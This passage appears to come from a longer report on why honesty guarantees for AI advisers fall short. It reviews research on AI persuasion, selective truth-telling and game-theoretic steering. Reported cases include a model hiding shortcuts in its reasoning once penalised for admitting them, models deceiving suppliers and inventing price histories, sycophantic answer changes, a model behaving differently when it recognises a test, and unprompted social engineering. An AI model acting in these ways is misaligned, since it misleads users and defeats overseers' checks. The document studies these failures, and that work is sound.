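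According to the accompanying safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions also increased by 26% over the same period. If the number of shortcuts grew by that much, then for every 100 at the start, 11 of which the model didn't mention in its reasoning, there were 126 at the end, 46 of which it didn't mention. Anyone who judged the model by its written reasoning would have thought it was improving. In a comparable run without the penalty on its reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. The run was small and contributed to no released model, and it concerned shortcuts in tasks rather than lies to a user. It still illustrates a risk for honesty training, because punishing a model for admitting something can teach it not to admit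 it.

### What a measured rate can support

An honesty test can show that a model lied in, say, 4% of the examples tested. Chance limits what this result can tell us, even about very similar questions. Suppose the minister's system told no lies in 500 test questions. A system that lied 0.6% of the time would have about a 5% chance of also telling none, because 0.994 to the power of 500 is roughly 0.05. The test therefore makes a rate above 0.6% unlikely but can't rule out a lower one. If she asked 2,000 questions a year, a rate of 0.6% would mean about 12 lies a year.

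This calculation assumes that her questions resemble those in the test. MASK's prompts push models to lie, so the rate in ordinary use could be much lower, though it could be higher under kinds of pressure that the test omits. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), three models each ran a simulated vending-machine business to make as much money as possible. All three deceived their suppliers, and Claude Opus 5.5 invented price histories to use in negotiations. Milder pressure can be enough to change an answer. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) documents reasoning models that abandoned correct answers when a user expressed doubt or appealed to authority, a form of sycophancy.

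The model may also recognise the test. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, examines Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, in which investigators looked at the model's internal activity as well as its words. They found that in 43% of the audit transcripts, the model treated the situation as a test and this affected a substantive choice, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, so readers can't tell whether the measured rates are too favourable, or by how much.

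A result also applies only to the version of the model that was tested. Less than five months after the UK institute found that all five models cheated, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) described a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models were far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The minister would need new tests each time her supplier updated the system.

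A guarantee of honesty would have to cover untested questions, including those the model knows more about than its examiners do. The proofs about scoring rules and oracles in earlier sections cover such questions, but only if a real system meets their assumptions. Tests require fewer assumptions and apply to systems people use, and their results can justify trusting one model more than another on a particular kind of question. But tests can't show that a model would remain honest when a lie would be useful and impossible to detect, because such a lie would not be counted in the results.

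MASK also does not test for deception by withholding true information, because Ren and colleagues chose to count only explicit falsehoods. If the minister's system reassured her that no dam of this design had ever failed, without mentioning that there were only two, it would still pass the test.

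## How true statements can mislead

A system that never states a falsehood still has to choose which truths to tell, how much space to give each, and how to order and word them. These choices can affect what a minister it advises decides to do.

Suppose she asks whether to pay for a national screening test for a heart condition, and the system has the results of a trial in which 10,000 people took the test and 10,000 similar people did not. Over ten years, the condition killed 50 people in the unscreened group and 40 in the screened group. The test also gave false alarms to 600 healthy people, and 30 people suffered serious complications from the follow-up procedure.

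The system could make the programme look good through selection, by reporting the ten fewer deaths and leaving out the 30 complications. If it had to mention both, it could spend three paragraphs on the deaths and half a sentence on the complications. It could also put the complications after a long table of costs, where a busy reader may have stopped reading. It could also choose how to frame the main result. "Screening cut deaths from the condition by 20%" and "screening raised the share of people who did not die of the condition from 99.5% to 99.6%" describe the same ten deaths, but the first sounds like a much better reason to spend money.

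A fact-checker would find no errors in these sentences. The system might not intend the effect, since it could have learned to open with the 20% if its training rewarded answers that people acted on.

The minister can best protect herself by asking what the system has left out. Economists have studied how well this works when the speaker can't lie, when nobody can check the speaker's claims, and when the speaker decides what to investigate.

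### What a sceptical reader can infer from silence

Under some conditions, a speaker gains nothing by leaving things out. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller with a box that can hold up to 100 apples. He knows how many are inside, and he can be vague or silent but can't lie. If he says that there are at least six, the buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, because if there were seven, he could have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, she should conclude that the box is empty. The seller therefore does best to state the exact number.

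*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) proved a similar result for a salesman with many pieces of data about a product. If the buyer can tell when he is withholding something, she assumes the worst about it, so he discloses everything that matters to her decision. A minister who reasoned this way would treat an answer that omitted complications as a sign that they were serious.

Grossman's argument assumes that the seller can't lie, that anyone can check his claims for free after the sale, that explaining them costs nothing, and that the buyer knows the seller has the information. The buyer also knows that the seller wants a high price. But the minister may not know whether her system leans towards screening or against it, in which case she can't tell which omissions should worry her.

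Restrictions on a system, such as the common limit on answer length, can make these assumptions less realistic. Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few of the available facts, and found an equilibrium in which the salesman always reports the most favourable ones. Suppose ten studies have examined a policy, and the system has room to describe two. Each study has an 80% chance of a favourable result if the policy works and a 50% chance if it is useless. The minister initially thinks both possibilities are equally likely. Two favourable studies chosen at random should raise her belief that the policy works to 72%. But if the system picked the best two of the ten, her belief should hardly move from 50%, because even a useless policy would have at least two favourable studies 99% of the time. She can correct for this selection only if she knows that there were ten studies and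 that the system chose the two most favourable.

Restricting a system's knowledge causes a different problem, because it gives the system an innocent reason for silence. In *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, a seller's tests are sometimes inconclusive. He announces high quality when he finds it and stays silent when he finds low quality, so buyers can't tell whether he is hiding a bad result or found nothing.

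For example, suppose 30 of every 100 dams have a crack, and for each dam there is a 40% chance that the system lacks a conclusive inspection. The system reports that a dam is sound if it knows this, and otherwise says nothing. It will be silent about all 30 cracked dams and about 28 of the 70 sound ones, so a dam it is silent about has a 52% chance of being cracked. If the minister knew that the system had seen a conclusive inspection of every dam, she could be certain that silence meant a crack. A system that withholds some answers for safety, as Scientist AI would, gives her another reason to think that silence might not mean a crack.

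Adding a second adviser with the opposite bias doesn't always help, even though each would have a reason to reveal what the other left out. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) found that when disclosing checkable information is costly, each adviser may disclose less because the other is there, and the listener can end up worse off than with only one.

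### Advice that nobody can check

Some claims are too complicated for the listener to verify. Grossman mentions a doctor who could explain his contribution to ulcer research only by giving the patient years of medical training. He would be tempted to say instead that he was the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is quick to say but hard to check. Much of what a capable system tells the minister could also be too complicated for the minister to verify.

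Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed advice from a better-informed speaker whose interests differ from the listener's. They proved that in equilibrium the speaker in effect reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in. Under some further assumptions, the listener does better when the speaker's interests are closer to the listener's. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected errors in the original proof that such equilibria exist.

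Suppose the cost of adequate flood defences is equally likely to be anywhere from £0 to £100 million. The minister wants to spend exactly what is needed. The system knows the true cost and wants her to spend £10 million more. For both, the loss from missing their preferred amount grows with the square of the error. If she took the system's figures at face value, it would add £10 million to the true cost. If she then subtracted £10 million from its figures, it would add £20 million, and so on, until she could learn nothing from its exact figures.

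The system could still give her useful information with a vaguer message, saying "low" when the need is below £30 million and "high" when it is above. She would then spend £15 million or £65 million, the middle of each range. If the need is exactly £30 million, the system's preferred sum is £40 million, and both amounts miss that by £25 million, so it gains nothing by moving the boundary. With a bias of only £1 million, it could distinguish up to seven ranges. With a bias of £25 million or more, it could tell her nothing useful.

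The minister can lose information even if the system says nothing false. "The need is between £30 million and £100 million" is true whenever the system would say "high", but she has no reason to believe anything more precise. If she had a good guarantee of honesty, she could accept the exact figure despite the system's bias. She could also accept it from a predictor she was confident had no stake in her budget.

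### Choosing what to investigate

A speaker who must report every finding cannot choose which ones to share. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that such a speaker can still gain by choosing what to investigate, even if the listener is perfectly rational and knows what the speaker is trying to do.

In the main example in "Bayesian Persuasion" (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), a prosecutor wants the judge to convict whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the right verdict, so she convicts if she thinks the defendant is at least 50% likely to be guilty. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, and the law requires him to report the full results.

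Without an investigation, the judge always acquits. With a perfect one, she convicts the 30% who are guilty. The prosecutor can do better with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and also for a fraction x of innocent ones. When the result points to guilt, the chance that the defendant is guilty is

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7x).

A flagged defendant is at least 50% likely to be guilty as long as the investigation flags no more than 3/7 of innocent defendants, so the prosecutor chooses one that flags 3/7 of them. Of every 100 defendants, it flags all 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge convicts all 60, and half of them are innocent.

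Her reasoning is sound. She thinks each flagged defendant is 50% likely to be guilty, and half of them are. She is certain that the other 40 are innocent, and she is right. Her average belief is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0%, or 30%, the same as before the investigation. But the investigation hasn't helped her. She reaches the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100, the same number she would have got right by acquitting everyone.

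The prosecutor gains because a small shift in the judge's belief can change her verdict. No investigation can change a rational listener's average belief, so if a minister set a repair budget in strict proportion to her belief that a dam was faulty, no choice of investigation could raise the average budget. A stricter threshold also limits the gain. If the judge required 90% certainty, the prosecutor could get at most about 33 convictions per 100 defendants, about three of them wrongful.

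The model assumes that the speaker can't distort or hide the results, which Kamenica and Gentzkow argue is realistic in some settings. US prosecutors must disclose important evidence that favours the defendant, and researchers must register clinical trials in advance if they want to publish in major medical journals. Even when the speaker can distort or hide results, the model gives an upper limit, because the speaker can't gain more from any other form of communication with the same listener. However eloquent the prosecutor is, and even if he can lie, a perfectly rational judge who initially sees a 30% chance of guilt will convict at most 60% of the time.

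An AI system with no power to act could still be in the prosecutor's position. Suppose 30% of the minister's dams need repairs, and she repairs a dam if it is at least 50% likely to need them. Suppose also that training has left her AI system with a tendency to favour repairs. When she asks how to inspect the dams, the system recommends a method that never misses a faulty dam but also flags three-sevenths of the sound ones. It can tell her both error rates, and "never misses a faulty dam" sounds like a good reason to choose the method. She then repairs 60 of every 100 dams instead of only the 30 that need it.

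It is less clear how far the model applies to more open-ended advice. In *Bayesian persuasion*, a LessWrong post, the economist Tadepalli applies it to persuasive AI but expects that listing all the possible states of the world would be practically impossible in most cases. A judge has to consider only guilt and innocence, but a minister who asks how to improve the health service has no such list of possibilities, so she can't calculate what a biased adviser would have chosen to look into.

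### An experiment with an instruction to be accurate

In these models, listeners reason perfectly and know what the speaker wants. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary people in four experiments with 3,996 US adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed it by text with a language model instructed to argue for or against the theory, and rated their belief again. An automated fact-checker classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

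The first three experiments used versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Two were allowed to invent evidence, and the third was told to persuade using only accurate and truthful arguments.

| Version of GPT-4o | Belief change when arguing for the theory | Belief change when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for | False claims when arguing against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
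| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard, told to be accurate | +4.55 | −10.98 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

Without the instruction, the model could raise belief in the theories about as well as lower it. With it, the model's arguments for the theories lost more than 60% of their effect, while its arguments against them stayed about as strong. Costello and colleagues call the third experiment exploratory because they didn't preregister it separately. They also recruited its participants separately, so the comparison with the standard model is not randomised.

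Part of the drop came from the 14.8% of conversations in which the model didn't argue for the theory, often because it began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing the other side. Belief fell by an average of 14.4 points in those conversations, so it must have risen by an average of nearly 8 points in the rest to produce the overall average rise of 4.55. The paper's discussion attributes the drop mainly to the model's failure to argue for the theory, but these figures suggest that weaker arguments contributed at least as much.

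The remaining effect doesn't come purely from true statements. Conversations in the third experiment contained an average of 12 checkable claims about the theory. If 5.9% of them were false when the model argued for the theory, there were about two false claims in every three of those conversations, and some may have been important.

Other results suggest that the model could mislead people without many falsehoods. Costello and colleagues found that in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, arguing for the theory still raised belief by 11.5 points with the standard model and 5.1 points with the accurate one, close to the overall averages. This comparison isn't randomised either, and some theories may have more true facts in their favour. In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief more than Gemini 3 Pro did (23.2 points versus 16.1), even though a smaller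 share of its claims were false (40.7% versus 88.6%). The models also differ in many other ways.

Costello and colleagues suggest that the accurate model was "paltering", which means using true statements to create a false impression. It could pick out suspicious facts, leave out their context, or combine two true claims to imply a false conclusion. A fact-checker who examines one claim at a time would miss this.

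Participants had little reason to become as sceptical as the buyers in Grossman's and Milgrom's models. In the first two experiments, they rated the model about equally unbiased whichever side it argued for. They also thought it gave them more new information and better arguments when it promoted the theory than when it argued against it.

### Corrections and refusals

After the conversations that promoted a theory, participants read a notice that the model might have used false information, then had a second conversation that rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, this correction cut belief in the theory by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. With the standard model, it cut belief by 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below the starting level.

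This is encouraging, but the conditions were unusually good. The correction came immediately, participants learned that the first conversation had probably misled them, and the correcting model had the full transcript, including the persuader's secret instructions. It also had false claims to rebut. If the minister's system had told her only true things about screening, a correction would need to supply the complications the system left out, which only someone who knew about them could do.

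The fourth experiment tested four newer models that had their usual safeguards and permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 each promoted the theories in at least 88% of conversations and raised belief in them by 16 to 23 points. When told to promote a theory, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 instead argued against it in 62.5% of conversations and refused outright in 15.6%. Only 3.6% of its claims were false, and belief fell by 14 points on average.

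Participants in this experiment also wrote mock social media posts before and after the conversation. Arguing against a theory cut the share who would post in its favour by 23.9 percentage points. Arguing for it raised that share by less than 9 points with every model, even when it changed beliefs considerably. Someone can therefore be influenced without showing it in public, so a ministry that looked only at what officials wrote or said might underestimate the effect of their conversations with a system.

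### Specifying and checking a duty not to mislead

Evans and colleagues want AI systems to avoid misleading people with true statements, but they leave this out of the standard they propose for regulation. They think such a rule would be so vague that developers wouldn't know what it required and outsiders would struggle to recognise violations or judge them fairly. Their narrower standard, the rule against negligent falsehoods from the first section, doesn't depend on why a system makes a statement or how the statement affects listeners, and it almost never requires a system to volunteer information. It would therefore allow the system to describe the screening trial without mentioning the complications.

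"Truthful AI" suggests that users deal with misleading answers by asking follow-up questions, which it calls "truthfulness amplification". The minister could ask whether she would change her mind about screening if she researched it for a day. A truthful system that knew about the complications would have to say that she might. She could also ask whether an independent firm of auditors would judge that the system had misled her in the last three minutes. If the auditors had published many such judgements, this question would have a reasonably clear answer, and a wrong answer could count as a falsehood under the narrow standard.

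This method turns a vague duty into a factual question that a system can answer in one word, so it could work even over a very limited channel. To check the answers, the ministry could ask the system for the probability that the auditors would find each conversation misleading, send the auditors a random sample of the conversations, and score the system's forecasts with a proper scoring rule. The auditors would have to judge without seeing the forecasts, which could influence their verdicts.

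The auditors can identify an omission only if they know what the system left out. If the system knows more than they do, it might honestly predict that they would find nothing wrong. The minister could instead ask whether the system chose its words to convince her of something. But Evans and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can judge the answers to such questions only from indirect evidence, unless researchers develop reliable tools for looking inside the model.

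Another option is to apply the duty of honesty to the conclusion rather than to each sentence, so that a system must not argue for something it has good reason to think false. GPT-5.2's behaviour shows that a capable model can come close to following this rule on conspiracy theories. The rule is less useful for questions such as whether to fund screening, where a reasonable person could support either conclusion and the problem is what the system left out.

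Anthropic's guidance for Claude, described in the first section, covers omissions because it forbids creating false impressions through selective emphasis. Testing for a false impression requires finding out what readers believe. The ministry could give some officials the system's answer about screening and others the full trial report, then ask both groups how many people suffered complications and whether they would fund the programme. Large differences would suggest that the answer was misleading, whether or not the system intended it to be. Such tests would be too slow and expensive to run for every answer, and officials might misunderstand the full report too.

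Even a perfect test for false impressions wouldn't detect the prosecutor's strategy, because the judge has no false beliefs. Neither does the minister who repairs 60 dams after an inspection whose error rates she knows. To prevent this kind of steering, she would need to choose the inspection method herself, or have it chosen by an engineer with no stake in how many dams she repairs.

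## How far conversation changes minds: the experiments

The judge in the prosecutor example reasons perfectly, which limits how often any adviser can change her verdict. Real people might be easier to influence than she is, or they might ignore the adviser. Researchers have tested this by paying people to exchange text messages with language models. Unlike the minister's system, these models are instructed to change the person's mind, so the results measure how well they can persuade, not how likely they are to try.

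### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several groups of human persuaders across 18,978 conversations. In three of the four experiments, each participant rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a statement about UK policy, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a model.

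Ratings can change for reasons unrelated to the arguments, so a control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic. A persuader's effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, adjusted for their initial ratings. If both groups start with the same average, and the persuaded group ends at 60 and the control group at 50, the effect is 10 percentage points.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
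|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

In each row, the two figures add up to the AI models' own effect, about 13 points. Individual changes can be much larger than this average. Among participants who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human persuader, depending on the group.

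The tournament winners had beaten more than 1,000 other entrants over four rounds. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research time, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers also estimated each persuader's effect in the first two experiments. The best individual's effect was 9.9 points, 4 points less than that of the AI models.

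Most of the effect faded. When 2,782 participants rated the same statements again five to ten months later, the AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Fading limits the damage to public opinion, but it wouldn't undo a decision made soon after the conversation, such as a minister's order to rebuild the dam.

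### Shorter and slower replies

The AI models wrote an average of 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. Hackenburg and colleagues tried to close the gap in persuasiveness by making changes on both sides.

They began by coaching 43 of the debaters for about eight hours. A coaching tool let the debaters practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable factual claims per conversation, but their effect rose by only 1 point, which could be chance. They trailed the AI models in the same experiment by 4.1 points. On the same basis, the uncoached debaters had trailed by 6.0. (The 4.6 in the table comes from an analysis that pools three experiments.)

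The researchers also limited the length and speed of the AI's replies. They aimed for an average of 51 words per reply, got 55, and delayed each reply by about 92 seconds. Under these limits, the AI's estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way.

The restricted AI's replies were 81% shorter, but its effect compared with the control group fell by only about 4.2 points, or 30%, from 14 points to nearly 10. If the minister's staff limited her system to 50 words per answer and slowed it down, it might still be as persuasive as a coached debating champion.

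The experiment can't show whether length or speed mattered more, because the researchers changed both together. The restricted AI also held longer conversations than the debaters it tied with, averaging 6.4 exchanges to their 4.7, so it wrote about 350 words per conversation to their 280. With a limit on total words, it might have been less persuasive than the debaters.

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI's lead comes from how much information it provides. The restriction cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points, while their sense of being understood fell by about 7. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. This is a correlation, since nobody varied the number of claims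 alone, but it holds among the human persuaders as well as among the AI models.

Extra claims seem to bring diminishing returns. Going from 12 claims to 37 added about 4.2 points, or roughly 2.6 points per doubling. If this pattern continued below 12, the AI's influence would approach zero only at about one claim per conversation. None of these experiments tested so few claims, so they provide little evidence about a low-bandwidth oracle that answers "yes" or "no". People might follow a one-word answer because they trust its source.

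### What makes a model more persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the source of Simon's figures in the first section, examines which of a developer's choices matter most. The study covered 707 political issues in more than 91,000 persuasive conversations.

Model size affected persuasion less than one might expect. A tenfold increase in the computing used for a model's initial training was associated with about 1.6 points more persuasion. Two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size but had different later training were 3.5 points apart.

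The researchers also trained a scoring model to predict which replies would change people's minds. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the participant saw the one with the highest score. This raised the effect of a small Llama model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to about 9, which matched or exceeded the effect of an unmodified GPT-4o from August 2024. So a developer who gives the minister a small model can't assume it will be unpersuasive. But the scoring model was a version of GPT-4o, so the result doesn't show that a small model could do this without a larger one.

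Information about the user made little difference to how persuasive the models were. Telling them about a participant's existing views, or training them on such details, added about 0.4 points on average. These results suggest that keeping the minister's file away from her system wouldn't make the system much less persuasive in a single conversation, though it may be sensible for other reasons.

The most effective of eight instructions to the model was to supply facts and evidence. It produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be persuasive. Better-known techniques such as moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, did worse than the simple instruction.

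The more persuasive models were often less accurate. When instructed to supply facts, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate. With other instructions it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. Using 25 and 10 as round figures, the instruction to supply facts doubled the number of accurate claims per conversation, from about 8 to 16, and more than quadrupled the number of inaccurate ones, from about 2 to 9.

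The persuasion doesn't seem to have depended on false claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to use invented information, its accuracy fell slightly and it became no more persuasive. In the later study with the debaters, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Participants were also hardly any more likely to suspect a persuader of lying when more of its claims were false.

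So a guarantee of honesty would protect the minister from many falsehoods she wouldn't notice, but it probably wouldn't make an adviser with plenty of true material much less persuasive. In the previous section's conspiracy experiments, instructing the model to argue accurately made it less persuasive mainly when it was arguing for a theory with few supporting facts, whereas both sides of a policy dispute usually have plenty.

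### From opinions to actions

Participants can change their answer on a rating scale without committing to any action. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear weapons and the treatment of pigs. A signature counted only if the person entered their name and email address on a petition page and agreed to receive messages from the campaign. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Now Out-Persuades Champion Debaters and Professional Fundraisers* that the share rose from about 21% to about 40%.

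The strategies that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. In the second experiment, supplying facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions but increased signatures the least, by 16.2 points. A prompt that let the model combine all the strategies increased signatures the most, by 23.7 points. Hackenburg and colleagues found no significant correlation between the two effects in either experiment, but with only eight strategies, whose effects on signing differed by at most 7.5 points, a real correlation would have been hard to detect. It is more informative that opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the increase in signatures came mainly from people who already had.

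This second kind of influence would be easy to miss. A conversation could lead a minister who already half favours a new dam to approve it this week without changing her opinion of it. An auditor who compared her beliefs before and after would find no difference.

In the donation experiment, the fourth in the study with the debaters, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. They first talked either to Claude Opus 4.6, which was instructed to explain what a donation would achieve, or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. The AI increased the average donation by 21.3p compared with a control group, more than three times the canvassers' increase of 6.6p. When the researchers offered participants a new £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

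The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (December 2026) reviewed two years of the Institute's own research, with more than 80,000 participants, and concluded that AI systems can outperform human experts in short text conversations. The Institute's researchers worked on all three of the studies above, so the review doesn't independently confirm them. A separate team has since found a large effect from a single persuasive conversation, in an experiment designed to find out how often such conversations happen.

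### Eight weeks of unannounced persuasion

For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of the voters into three groups for another eight weeks. One group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used the normal chatbot, and one of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

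The researchers report the effects in standard deviations, which measure how spread out people's answers are. On the five-point scale here, one standard deviation was about 1.4 points. Eight weeks of unannounced persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. If the answers follow a bell curve, the first effect would move someone from the middle of the group to the 51st percentile, and the second to the 64th. In a vote on a proposal to pay $1,500 a month, support would shift by about 1 and 21 percentage points respectively, though the 1-point shift could be due to chance.

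Part of the reason is that the subject rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the people with the persuasive chatbot had seen it mention basic income. The researchers then added economic news and suggested questions to every group's home page, and the share reached 60%. Being in the persuasive group raised the chance of seeing at least one argument by 51 percentage points. If people who saw none were unaffected, the effect on those who did was

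0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations.

Rarity therefore explains a factor of about two, and the open conversation was still five times as effective. The arguments outside the open conversation were also much shorter, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Some of the effect may have faded before the final survey. Among people who had an opening for the subject in the last 24 hours, the corresponding estimate was 0.14, although this comparison isn't randomised. More exposure didn't seem to increase the effect. The third of users whose earlier conversations offered the most openings saw more than twice as many arguments as the bottom third, but didn't change their minds any more than the bottom third did.

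Users with the persuasive chatbot also rated it as slightly more biased and more likely to be trying to persuade them, and they were less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would struggle to persuade its users both effectively and secretly just by changing a chatbot's instructions.

A smaller experiment within the same project is closer to the minister's situation. During the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was instructed to present either a more positive view of it or a balanced one. The users raised the subject themselves, so the chatbot didn't have to wait for a chance to discuss it. The positive version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. This is about half the effect of the open conversation and five times that of the eight-week campaign,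 though the topics and questions were different.

### Whether laboratory effects carry over

Simon argues that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them. He cites an estimate that language models cost $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. Saving a quarter to a half is useful to a campaign, but modest for a technology that can produce arguments almost for free.

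In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) looks for effects in the 2026 US midterm elections and finds none. When one campaign used chatbots to text voters, 1.7% replied, and 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is two or three of every thousand voters texted. Campaigns also spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans did about 90% of the spending, yet Democrats outperformed their polls by about four points in key races. Tadepalli calls the laboratory studies "easy-mode persuasion", because participants have agreed to pay attention and probably don't hold their views very strongly.

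The reply rate is direct evidence about attention. The election results are weaker evidence, because many things affect votes and because an advertisement made with AI is not a conversation. Tadepalli also points to foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT and reached almost nobody. The ratings he quotes come from OpenAI's first report on the subject, which covered five operations and models much older than those that beat the debaters.

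There is also evidence that the choice of participants inflates laboratory results. When Velez and colleagues tested conversations about basic income on people from a paid survey site, the effects were 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations for two models. In the main experiment, where registered voters had used the chatbot for months, the effect of the open conversation was 0.36. The gap is large, although the tests also differed in other ways.

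Hackenburg and colleagues counter that some of the effect lasted for months, which would be surprising if participants had only been careless or trying to please the researchers. They accept that long conversations are hard to arrange outside a paid study. Their experiments may understate the AI's persuasive effect, because participants weren't told when the persuader was an AI. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes studies in which everyone talked to a language model, but some believed it was a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less, apparently because they thought it couldn't change its mind, and it persuaded them more.

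The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings...*, accepts the gap between laboratory and real-world persuasion, and adds that persuasion is harder to measure than skill at mathematics or cybersecurity. Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, still ranks persuasion among the most important capabilities to worry about, because AI influence is within the human range today but may soon exceed it. Experiments on present models cannot show whether it will.

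The argument about attention is much weaker for a restricted adviser. Elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026, according to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues, so a chatbot trying to swing an election would seldom get the chance. The minister, however, installed her system to ask it about dams and banks. She raises the subject herself, reads the whole answer and has the power to act on it. Velez and colleagues say more generally that a chatbot has the most opportunity to persuade when users bring up politics themselves. The minister's system could still influence her decisions even if the government kept it away from the public entirely.

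### Aims, expertise and trust

In all of these experiments, researchers chose the target opinion and told the model to pursue it. Nobody has measured what a system would do in pursuit of its own aim, when it might choose which subjects to raise or wait until the minister was tired. The chatbot in the eight-week experiment was deliberately restrained and could mention basic income at most once per session. The UK AI Security Institute describes one case from its own testing in which a model attempted persuasion without being asked to. While working on a cybersecurity challenge, the model used social engineering (manipulating people to get past security) to try to get a software project's maintainer to accept malicious code. Unlike an oracle, this model could approach the maintainer directly, and a single incident doesn't show how often this would happen or how well it would work.

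The participants were also members of the public answering questions outside their work. In the study with the debaters, AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. That is a small reduction, and even the better-informed group was drawn from a survey panel and not from specialists such as dam engineers. An expert might spot a weak claim that the public would miss, or might trust a fluent technical answer because it sounds like a colleague's. The minister can also take a week over her decision and ask for a second opinion. No participant faced a comparable decision, and the largest sum at stake in the donation experiment was £1.

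Most of the conversations were between strangers. The eight-week experiment came closest to a lasting relationship. In it, people who trusted the chatbot at the start seemed to move more (0.060 standard deviations) than those who didn't (0.021), but the difference could easily be chance. Studies of attachment to chatbots, which the next section covers, follow people for longer, but they don't test whether an adviser with a long record of good answers can change an official's decision. The minister's trust would be based on evidence that no participant had. If her system had been right about 40 dams in a row, she would have good reason to believe it about the next one and less reason to check its answer.

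## Influence in everyday use: flattery, attachment and biased advice

The minister's system could change her decisions even if nobody instructed it to persuade her. This could happen if it had learned in training to agree with her, if she grew attached to it, or if it favored one side on questions with no single right answer.

### How ratings teach a model to agree

Sycophancy can come from an ordinary training method. People see two answers to the same question and choose the one they prefer. A second model, the preference model, learns to predict their choices and gives each answer a score. Developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly. Users' ratings of the new version can provide data for another round of training.

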